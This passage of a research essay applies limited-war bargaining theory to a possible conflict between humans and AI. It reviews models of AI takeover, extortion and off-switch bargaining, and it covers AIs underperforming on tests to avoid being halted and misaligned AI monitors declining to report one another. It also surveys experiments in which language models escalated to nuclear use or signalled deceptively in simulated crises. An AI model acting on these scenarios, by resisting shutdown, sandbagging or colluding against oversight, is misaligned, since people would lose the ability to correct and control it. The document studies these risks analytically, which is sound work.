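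- There may be no AI prisoners or hostages, so humans could not promise to treat them well in return for the good treatment of human prisoners.

A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Goldstein argues that a player cannot copy an attack when the attacker has no counterpart to the target. If an AI cut off a city's water supply, people would have no AI city to do the same to. They could shut down a data centre instead, but the AI could not easily tell what limit they were trying to restore.

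Goldstein mentions other pressures that could make a conflict harder to contain. AIs may act so quickly that people have to rush their decisions and make more mistakes. A shift in relative power could cause the kind of fear that has turned neighbouring ethnic groups against each other. Leaders might also blame AI for unemployment and start a war as a distraction, as some scholars think Argentina's government did over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

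### Could new lines replace the missing ones?

The earlier cases suggest several objections that neither Goldstein nor the commenters on his LessWrong post raise. One is that he conflates two of the conditions for restraint, a recognisable line and a reply in kind. Symmetry makes it easier to reply in kind, but both sides can recognise a limit that isn't symmetrical. In Korea, the targets each side spared did not have to match one for one.

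Still, each side in Korea had something valuable within the other's reach. The war in Vietnam was more lopsided, but the United States observed several limits there, so limited war between very unlike opponents is possible. An AI might lack some of the American reasons for restraint, since it might have no powerful neighbours to fear and no public to persuade. Japan's gas attacks on China show what can happen to a side that cannot retaliate.

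Goldstein's claim that engineers will invent AI agents "from whole cloth", with no particular knowledge of culture and history, is also open to objection. A model trained on human writing can probably predict that people will react very differently to an attack on a hospital than to one on an advertising company, even if its engineers know little history.

This helps with only half of the problem. People have no comparable record of what an AI would consider a serious attack, so they could make one without knowing it. An AI could also recognise a human limit but have no reason to respect it. In Goldstein's game, it would hold back only if it expected humans to do the same. A later section covers experiments on whether models choose the same focal points as people.

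An AI may also have more to lose than his list suggests. Besides hardware, it has weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), and it may have permission to use accounts, tools and money. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) says humans can affect an AI through resources such as labour and chips, and through the harm they can do to it. Goldstein partly accepts this, since one of his proposed remedies matches human cities with computing clusters of equivalent value, which would work only if AIs cared about losing the clusters.

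Withdrawing permissions may be the best way for people to reply in kind to an AI's violation. They can remove its access to one system, see how it behaves, and then restore the access, whereas nobody can restore a bombed city. They can also make the withdrawal roughly proportionate to the violation. Control over an AI's weights gives people less leverage if the AI has hidden a copy. Permissions would also lose their value to an AI that could break into the systems it wanted.

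These objections weaken Goldstein's claim that a lack of symmetry may push the conflict inescapably towards total war. He shows that many familiar limits would be one-sided or meaningless, but he does not show that the two sides could not find others. States did not have ready-made rules for cyber conflict either, and according to Fischerkeller and Harknett, they have been working them out through repeated interaction. Humans and AIs might have much less time to do this, though. States took years, and none of their early mistakes was fatal.

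### Who the two sides are

One commenter on Goldstein's LessWrong post objected that his argument wrongly assumes a unified human side and a unified AI side. Goldstein replied that the paper discusses this issue without resolving it. His key assumption is only that one AI, or several acting together, gains enough power to compete strategically with states.

Goldstein describes how AIs might come to act together. They could start by going on strike against the companies that employ them, then pool resources for research, make joint decisions by online polling and set up forces to protect themselves. A group might use cyberattacks to punish AIs that refused to cooperate. Even without a government, AIs could fight a civil war inside a human state, perhaps as guerrillas. He notes that most wars today are civil wars, and that these cause most war deaths.

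This is a reasonable answer to whether AIs could fight a war, but limiting a war requires more organisation. A loose alliance can do a lot of damage without being able to stop its members from crossing a line. If five AI groups each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 59%. That is high enough for humans to hold back under Goldstein's original payoffs, but not if being exploited means a loss of 0.2. With ten groups, the chance falls to about 35%, which is too low in either case.

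Copies of the same model might behave so similarly that they either all held back or all attacked, in which case the number of groups would matter much less. Human governments and companies don't behave this similarly, so the number of human groups would still matter to an AI deciding whether to trust "humanity". *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* leaves conflicts with several AIs or human groups to future work, noting that two AIs hostile to humans might join forces or compete.

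Another commenter doubted that an AI would be capable of negotiating at all, and compared the danger to a hurricane or an incoming asteroid. Goldstein's paper considers only AIs that can reason strategically, so the objection limits the scope of his argument more than it refutes it. Ordinary negotiation also isn't necessary, because tacit bargaining requires only that each side changes its behaviour in response to what the other does or is likely to do, which a hurricane cannot do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, for example, models humans and AI as influencing each other through what they supply, consume and inflict, without explicit talks.

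AIs might be better than people at some kinds of bargaining. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. If an AI could prove that it would keep to a limit, humans could have the confidence that Goldstein's game requires without any traditional focal point. But the post is about AIs bargaining with each other. People might not be able to check an AI's proof, and they would have no similar way to prove that they would hold back.

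## Whether a stronger AI would have reason to accept limits

In Goldstein's bargaining model, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, however strong the AI becomes. Suppose the AI is certain to win, and war would destroy 20% of the resources. The AI can expect to end up with 80% by fighting, so it should accept any larger share. Humans would get nothing from a war, so they should accept whatever is left. The deal therefore gives humans at most 20%, the amount war would have destroyed. A much stronger AI would probably also win with less destruction, which would shrink the most humans could get.

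Restraint requires two sides that can hurt or help each other and expect this to continue. Both conditions may weaken as AI grows stronger.

### Barnett's case for a settlement

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that even a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human goals, would usually rather settle than fight. In comments on a forum post about Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), he pointed out that many social scientists explain peace by what each side would lose in a war, not by shared values. Simple economic models assume that strangers, firms and countries care nothing for one another, yet they rarely predict that war will be the norm. He thinks these models still apply when one side is much stronger than the other. Goldstein says that an exchange between Barnett and the computer scientist Wei Dai partly inspired his own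 paper.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it had roughly human abilities, theft or violence could get it imprisoned or switched off, and it would make no paperclips. It would do better to buy them, provided the law let it own property. As AI came to dominate the economy, people would be less able to retaliate, but Barnett thinks they would also be less of an obstacle. Similarly, few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who might be easy to defeat but do not obstruct anyone.

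The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied with a different example, in which an AI could double its expected wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, even allowing for a 40% chance of getting caught. The peaceful alternative is for people to pay it not to, which is extortion. Once they have paid, the same AI or another one could make a larger demand five minutes later. Byrnes expects war to take fewer resources and become less risky for AIs over time, while humans have less and less to offer. Eventually, the negotiated solution that both sides prefer to war could be that humans are "allowed to die painlessly if they don't resist".

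Barnett answered that extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He expected that people could still get something like a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

Byrnes could accept Barnett's original argument, which is about whether an AI would prefer a deal. He objects that the deal might be terrible for humans. An AI can have good reason to avoid total war and still offer terms that no one would have chosen before AI existed.

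Whether a deal is good also depends on what it is compared with. In an example from *Agenda*, a plan for trading with partly misaligned AIs, an AI that would almost certainly win a war demands 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans the rest. For humans, this is much better than fighting and far better than owning part of one planet. But *Agenda* calls this outcome a catastrophic failure of alignment, presumably because people could have had far more from an AI that shared their goals. Barnett uses a lower standard when he says he could accept humans receiving less than 1% of world income if they lived well on it.

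### How much leverage humans would need

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* compares a peaceful settlement with life before AI. In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and three quantities determine whether humans can come out ahead:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. It runs from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for complete independence.
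- γ is the cost humans can impose. It is the output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- *n* is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, humans held all resources and *s* was 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, the share humans need to live as well as before, *n*, is 10%.

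An AI that cares nothing for people gives up resources only to keep their help or to avoid the harm they can do. Human help is worth 1 − θ of its output, and avoiding the harm is worth γ. A settlement that the AI prefers to no deal, and that leaves humans better off than before AI, therefore exists only if

***n* < 1 − θ + γ.**

If humans also need a minimum share to keep their labour and institutions going, a settlement is certain to exist only when that share is also below the limit.

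Suppose *n*, the smallest share of resources humans need for a good settlement, is 10%. An AI that is 70% independent will concede up to 30% of the resources in exchange for human help alone. At 95% independence, it will concede only 5% for help, so humans must also be able to reduce its output by more than 5%. If it is fully independent, a good settlement exists only if humans can reduce its output by more than 10%.

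In the last case, the AI would be better off if humans did not exist, and it leaves them resources only because they could harm it. This is Schelling's power to hurt, and it is enough for a limited conflict. But γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce, so as that output grows, γ falls unless people's ability to do harm grows as fast. If people can destroy 20 units of output when the AI can produce 100, γ is 20%. If the AI can later produce 1,000 and people can still destroy only 20, γ is 2%. A good settlement then requires *n* to be below 2%, which means that resources held by humans must be more than 50 times as productive as before AI.

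Barnett's optimism therefore depends on the cost of meeting human needs falling at least as fast as people lose leverage. Mohseni doubts that this cost can keep falling indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. He accepts that an AI with limited wants might leave people alone. But an AI that kept wanting more resources could outbid people for land and energy without ever attacking them, so they would not fare like Barnett's hunter-gatherers.

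He also agrees with Barnett that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm people who care only about consumption. But people may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI, and an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist that, even if it can easily feed them.

### A good settlement may exist and still not happen

Even when humans have enough leverage for a good settlement, the AI may be able to get one that is worse for them. Without a deal, people might end up with far less than they had before AI, because they could lose much of it in a conflict. An AI with all the bargaining power needs to offer them only slightly more than they would have without a deal.

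Suppose that *n* is again 10%, humans can inflict a 20% loss, and a conflict would halve human welfare. The AI would give up almost 20% of the resources if it had to. But under Mohseni's formulas humans would accept anything above about 3.8%, so an AI that could make a final offer would avoid war by offering little more than that. If the two sides had equal bargaining power, the Nash bargaining solution would also avoid war, giving humans about 10.5%, barely more than they need.

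People can also lose leverage by competing with one another. If the AI can buy what it needs from several similar groups, they will undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. A single company or government that controlled the AI's supply of chips might therefore do well from a settlement while everyone else did badly. Competition between AIs increases human leverage, but in Mohseni's model it raises the human share only to 1 − θ, which is zero once AIs are fully independent.

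Once humans have no leverage, they can stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. An AI that cares gives up resources, so variants that do not care may spread faster. Suppose each AI that cares leaves people 10% of its resources, and monitors catch half of the AIs that leave nothing. The penalty must then take more than 20% of an offender's resources to keep offenders from spreading faster. Using AIs as the monitors makes this less stable, because if misaligned AIs do not report each other, fewer offenders are caught as misaligned AIs become more common. If monitors catch half of offenders when nearly all AIs are aligned, the penalty is 50%, and misaligned AIs never report each other, the misaligned ones die out when they are below 60% of the population and take over when they are above it.

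### An AI that lives off human output

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic about how long people will remain useful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he considers an AI so strong that people can neither punish nor escape it. The AI can either seize everything they have or take a regular share and leave them enough to keep working. Thompson compares the second option to the behaviour of a rational autocrat.

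Suppose that seizing everything yields 10 now and 2 in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce little. Taking a share yields 6 every period. If *w* is the AI's weight on the future, as in the earlier repeated games, restraint is worthwhile when

*w* ≥ (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5.

This condition has the same form as the one for poison gas, but here the penalty for a violation is lost production, and nobody has to retaliate. Thompson expects an AI to meet the condition easily, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

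The figure of 2 depends on human work remaining valuable. If the AI could use the seized land and machinery itself and get 5 per period, *w* would have to be at least 0.8. If it could get 6, restraint would be worthwhile only if the AI valued the future as much as the present. Thompson replies that even an AI that is better than people at everything may prefer to leave some work to them and use its own computing power for something more valuable. Mohseni accepts that people might always add something in this way. But what they add would have to be worth more than the share they need to live on, and nothing guarantees that.

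Thompson also considers rival AIs that rule different areas. If people can move, an AI that takes too much loses them to a neighbour, so each has a reason to take less. He describes a way for people to trade even with a powerful AI that has no long-term interest in them. People can produce only enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance for more. It cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. This works only if the AI wants the goods enough to pay early and wait. Otherwise it ignores people and they stay at subsistence.

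Thompson himself says that humans do worse in each successive case. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, suggesting that a patient AI might give its slaves food, healthcare and education because healthy, educated people produce more. An AI could therefore have a lasting interest in limits even if people found life under them intolerable.

### Promises made before a power shift

All these settlements also have to last. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources, and an AI now has a 30% chance of winning. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave the AI 40% of the resources than with a war. If the AI's chance of winning later rises to 70%, it can expect 56% from a war, so it no longer has reason to accept 40%. Humans could have foreseen this when they made the deal, so the AI's promise to keep to 40% was never believable. Wei Dai asked Barnett how humans would know that AIs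 would not dispossess them once they were stronger, and how people could tell that a proposed safeguard was not a trick. He also noted that societies have often killed or dispossessed groups that consume much more than they produce, such as landlords after communist revolutions.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a power shift. AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems may also help improve their successors, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

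Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 argument that rational parties may be able to avoid war when power shifts continuously, because they can keep adjusting the bargain. In the example, the AI would be content with 40% until its chance of winning passed 50%. Humans could then raise its share gradually, reaching 56% by the time its chance of winning was 70%. A sudden jump would require humans to recognise the change and give up 16 percentage points at once.

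Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expect AIs to pass through many intermediate levels of power. They compare an AI at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They conclude that people will have time to notice and correct problems. That time would also allow people to renegotiate. But an AI could pass through every intermediate stage too quickly for a government to respond.

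If the AI's power grows slowly, it is more likely to stay within limits, but those limits still shift against people. People end up conceding the same 56% whether the growth is slow or fast. If the AI's chance of winning kept rising towards 100%, they would eventually have to concede at least 80%.

Goldstein notes that a rising power may have less reason to demand new terms if it already profits from trade with the declining one. By Mohseni's reasoning, though, an AI would profit less from trade with people as it came to depend on them less.

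Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein compares them to the dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. His first AI example is a right to self-improvement. An AI would want to improve because greater ability would help it achieve almost any goal, while humans would want to stop it becoming stronger. If they allow it a little improvement as a compromise, it can use its new strength to demand more.

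The other example is an off-switch. An AI that agreed to have one would give humans the power to stop it from pursuing its goals, and would have to trust them not to use that power to impose worse terms. If humans gave up the switch, they would lose their easiest way to punish a broken promise. Compromise is hard because whichever side concedes also becomes less able to enforce the rest of the deal.

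Mohseni models bargaining between humans and AI in two periods. After the first, humans can either halt the development of more capable AI and keep their current terms, or let development continue and bargain again when the AI is stronger. They will halt if they expect the new terms to be worse for them, even when a different division of the gains from continuing would have left both sides better off. If the AI could bind itself in advance to such a division, humans would not need to halt and those gains would not be lost. But the AI might later become clever enough to defeat whatever device bound it. Mohseni therefore thinks people should try to build such devices while they can still halt development.

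### When peace is stable

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* gives a strict condition for a peace that needs no outside enforcement: the AI must expect to lose by attacking humans who trust it. If *r* is the risk of shutdown per period, the AI in this model keeps the peace only if a takeover, which always succeeds, would cost it more than

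***w* / (1 − *w*) − 1 / (1 − *w*(1 − *r*))**

periods' worth of reward. With *w* at 0.99 and *r* at 1%, this gives the earlier threshold of about 49. If humans could credibly reduce the risk to 0.1%, it would fall to about 8. With no risk of shutdown, the AI would not attack even if a takeover cost nothing beyond the period it took.

The model keeps the AI's loss from a takeover fixed, but a power shift would presumably reduce it. If the loss fell from 60 periods' reward to 40, an AI that had been peaceful at a 1% risk of shutdown would stay peaceful only if humans cut the risk below about 0.7%. If the loss fell to 8, the risk would have to fall to just under 0.1%. Humans could keep the peace for some time by using the off-switch less and less, until they had practically given it up.

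Patience makes the AI more willing to attack here, whereas in Thompson's model it restrains the AI. With the risk at 1%, an AI whose *w* is 0.9 would not attack even if a takeover cost nothing, while one whose *w* is 0.99 would attack at any cost below about 49. Thompson's patient AI holds back because a seizure would reduce what people produce for it later. Saklakov's AI has no such later loss, because takeover ends its dealings with humans and leaves its income intact. Caring about the future makes a side keep its promises only if the other side can still affect that future after a violation.

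Humans must also know that the AI would lose by attacking. Saklakov assumes that each side knows the other's incentives but warns that checking an advanced AI's incentives may take more computation than anyone can perform.

The AI's strength may be no easier to establish. Mohseni considers humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable but think such AIs are fairly uncommon. A capable AI can then gain by performing badly on tests. If being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it, and evaluators have a 30% chance of detecting the deception, it will hide its ability whenever it gives up less than 70 by doing so. Humans could mistake concealed strength for weakness, like the American officials who judged China weak in 1950. Catching an AI hiding its ability would not prove it hostile, because an aligned AI that wanted to continue its work would have the same reason to hide it.

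## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Goldstein, Barnett and Mohseni work out when an AI would gain by keeping a limit. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real system would notice the limit or keep it. Nobody can experiment on a war between humans and a powerful AI, so researchers have put existing language models in charge of states in imaginary crises and recorded how far they escalate. Nuclear crises suit this purpose because limited war theory developed around them and their main thresholds are well known.

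Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published one of the most detailed of these experiments, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

### How the crisis game worked

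In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, which Payne based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta had a much larger army. Payne made Alpha's president cautious and anxious not to look weak, and Beta's premier unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for mineral deposits and a plot to overthrow the government.

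On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously, so neither could see the other's signal or action before choosing its own. Each could see the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and serious deceptions stayed on the record for longer.

The models chose their actions from a 30-option ladder that Payne adapted from Kahn's. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 ran from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions, so they had to judge how far apart the steps were.

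The side that took the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out. Any action at or above nuclear signalling also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which moved it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

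### Where the models stopped

The table shows how often each model reached four thresholds. The percentages are out of 14, because Payne counted both sides of a model's game against itself.

| Threshold (score) | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Nuclear threat against cities (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
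| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In their written reasoning, all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, as Schelling would have expected, but recognising this threshold evidently did not persuade them to stop at it. At least one side used nuclear weapons tactically, meaning against military targets, in 95% of the games. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a separate account of the experiment, adds that the models expressed little horror at the prospect of all-out war, even though Payne had reminded them of its effects.

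The scoring gave the models a reason to cross the nuclear threshold, because a nuclear strike on conventional forces gained territory. A threat against cities also counted for no more than a much lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon.

Headlines about the experiment made nuclear use sound more frequent than it was. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or anything worse in at most 11% of its actions. The share of games with nuclear use can be much higher, because a single strike is enough for a game to count.

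All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the enemy seemed about to strike first. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a campaign of several tactical strikes, and the accident rule escalated both choices to all-out war. The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only escalate a model's choice and that Payne's totals for each model include them.

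Claude came closest to setting itself a limit. It often threatened to destroy cities but never chose to do so, reasoning that the threat showed resolve without using strategic weapons. It was also lucky to avoid an accidental all-out war, which was only two steps above that threat. If Claude made the threat once in each of nine games, with a 10% chance of accidental escalation each time, and escalations of one, two and three steps were equally likely, it would have only about a 54% chance of avoiding accidental all-out war in all nine. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 ever chose all-out war, so the difference in how often their games reached it (0% for Claude and 14% for GPT-5.2) doesn't show which model was more restrained.

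No model made any of the eight concessions in roughly 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which models chose 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have made the models better at escalating than at giving way, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's rules may be a simpler explanation for the models' refusal to concede. A concession lost territory at once and could help only if it persuaded the opponent to ease off later. Payne used territory to stand for any advantage that one side gains at the other's expense, which made the game close to what Schelling called pure conflict. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. Restraint requires a shared interest in limits, and the models had little, so their refusal to concede is weak evidence about how they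 would behave if both sides could gain from a settlement.

### Signals, threats and accidents

Claude's conduct would have misled an opponent that tried to bargain with it tacitly. For actions scoring below 200, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. It went further than it had signalled 70% of the time between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. At those higher levels, it almost never did less than it had signalled.

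Part of this pattern comes from Payne's method. He counted an action as matching if it scored within 50 points of the signal. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so a model could signal a military exercise, launch a full-scale assault and still be counted as matching. Higher on the scale, the steps are further apart, and a difference of one step usually counted as a mismatch. The measure therefore makes Claude look more reliable at low stakes than it was, but it does not explain why nearly all the mismatches at high stakes were toward escalation.

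Overall, GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tactic. Its actions exceeded its signals about as often as they fell short, so opponents could infer little from the signals.

Threats did not work well either. The models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Opponents de-escalated after 4 of the 28 tactical strikes (14%) for which Payne could observe a reply. Payne concludes that nuclear weapons in the game were better at taking territory than at deterring anyone. To judge the threats' effect, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without them.

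The models handled accidents much less calmly than the armies of the Second World War had handled accidental releases of gas. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation was unintended, as the Allied commander did at Anzio, but none did. Opponents generally took the accidents for deliberate aggression. In one game, Gemini planned to exploit the impression of recklessness its accident had created.

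One game stayed limited throughout. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory. Both sides apparently prioritised avoiding escalation over winning. Claude's game against itself lasted seven turns and ended when one side, which had been losing badly, threatened the other's cities. These are single games in different scenarios, so they are only weak evidence that copies of some models could keep limits with each other. Other models did not adopt GPT-5.2's restraint, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against them.

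### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a known deadline. Nine games were open-ended, apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, Payne set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game was 175 in the open-ended games, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in those with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended plays and in all eight with deadlines. It won none of its open-ended games against other models, but six of the eight with deadlines. Claude's and Gemini's average level of escalation hardly changed.

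The figure of 900 includes the two accidents. Using the options GPT-5.2 actually chose in those cases lowers the median to about 790, which is still far above 175.

This is what we would expect if restraint depends on continuing dealings, because an opponent cannot punish an attack made on the last turn. GPT-5.2's reasoning was similar at the end of the race for minerals, when it was behind. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Claude did something similar on turn 40 of an open-ended game against GPT-5.2, when it signalled 175 and then threatened the enemy's cities. But GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the game it played against itself, which also had a known last turn.

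Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. In one, he told the models that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders. None of the open-ended scenarios had stakes like these, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to the danger and not only to the deadline. It did not escalate as far in the race for minerals as in the other deadline scenarios, which suggests that the stakes mattered. However, Payne mentions that in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even though he had told it that survival required striking first. A proper test would run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

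If the effect is real, people could trigger it by accident. An AI that knew it would be shut down or retrained on a certain date would be like a player on its last turn, and its earlier good behaviour would be a poor guide to what it did next. Gemini twice made the mistake of relying on an opponent's past behaviour. Each time, it cited GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out, predicted that this would continue, and lost to a nuclear attack.

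### When the victim cannot reply

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game with no later rounds and no threat of retaliation. Each model advised a state in the last of ten rounds, after nine that Touchent had scripted. Only that state had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the opponent and won the game immediately. Touchent instructed the models to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Launching was always the best move under the rules, so any restraint had to come from something other than self-interest.

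Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. In English, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched every time, even when their state held 55% of the disputed resource to the opponent's 10% and would have won without launching. This is the behavior the repeated game predicts when the victim cannot retaliate.

Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its state was losing, but never when it was level or ahead. So it showed some restraint, but not enough to accept defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between, launching in 40% of runs when its state was already winning.

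The language of the instructions made a large difference to how often Sonnet launched. When the two states were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Touchent then kept the instructions in English, put Sonnet's state in the lead, and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up the harm an attack would do to people, which the instructions had not mentioned. In English too, Sonnet launched less often when it used moral language. Among the 30 ordinary English runs in which its state was ahead, it launched in 1 of the 13 with moral language and 11 of the 17 without.

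This kind of restraint does not depend on anyone's ability to retaliate, so it would be valuable to people who had lost their leverage over an AI. But they could hardly rely on a limit that may hold or fail depending on which language a model reasons in. Some models also lacked this restraint, launching almost every time in both English and Japanese.

### Older and newer models

The earliest well-known experiment of this kind produced much less violence than Payne's. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations over 14 days, with the same model playing all eight. It tested five models and ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. Each day, every nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes.

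All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate later, even in the scenario with no initial conflict. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in that scenario rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not predict these jumps. Every model built up its armed forces, although disarmament was available and improved a nation's standing.

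Nuclear strikes were rare in most of the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none, and strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. That gap is good evidence that training can change how far a model escalates. Rates were higher in Payne's study, but his states began in a crisis and gained territory by escalating, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more prone to escalate since 2024.

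*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test than Payne's, found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the half or so that concerned escalation, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording, shuffled the order of the options, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

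Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. They chose not to escalate in about a third to nearly three fifths of their answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 experiments. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, used tactical nuclear weapons in all of Payne's deadline games, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every language and situation. These rates measure different things, but that cannot account for so large a gap. The same model can avoid nuclear use or choose it depending on the rules. Payne's and Touchent's rules rewarded escalation, and both studies put GPT-5.2 under a deadline or in a last round, while Jensen and colleagues' benchmark had no winner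 and no next move.

The benchmark also provides some evidence on whether deadlines or high stakes changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios stating that the nation's survival was at risk and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2's rate of choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose only from 12.8% to 17.0%. High stakes alone may therefore not explain why its behaviour changed so much in Payne's game, although a sentence added to a single question is a much weaker pressure than a whole game about survival.

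The choice of state mattered more. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. In a small sample of answers that the researchers examined in detail, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This gives some support to the idea that models can recognise existing human limits and take them into account.

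The models were much less consistent than an opponent would need. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If an AI's choice varies this much when the situation has not changed, people cannot easily tell whether a new action is a signal, and separate copies of the AI may not keep to the same limit.

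Models that were more cautious in a crisis were not necessarily more willing to accept arms control. Of all the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often chose not to escalate, but it refused to cooperate with arms control in 69% of its answers on that subject. GPT-5.2, which escalated more readily, refused in 44%. The only options in these questions were to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers let models propose something else, the models often offered to cooperate on conditions.

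### Models that play for a state

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That objection matters little here, where the question is how AI systems behave. But it does rule out one popular reading of Payne's results, that AI is more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, because he had no human players to compare the models with. Jensen and colleagues had none either.

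Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalated because they learned from published writing on strategy, which has a great deal on threats and resolve but little on how to live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar two years earlier. Neither group tested the idea, but it is consistent with the models not using the concessions available to them. If it is correct, the models were imitating states as strategists describe them, and might behave differently in a conflict that this literature does not cover.

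In all four experiments, the models acted for states, and in Payne's and Rivera's their opponents were other models. No model was pursuing its own interests against people. A model that plays Alpha loses nothing when Alpha's cities are destroyed, whereas an AI in a real conflict with humans could have something of its own to lose. That might make it more careful than the models were in these games. It might also put the AI in the position where GPT-5.2 was most dangerous, facing a defeat it could not recover from.

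## Language models in coordination and repeated games

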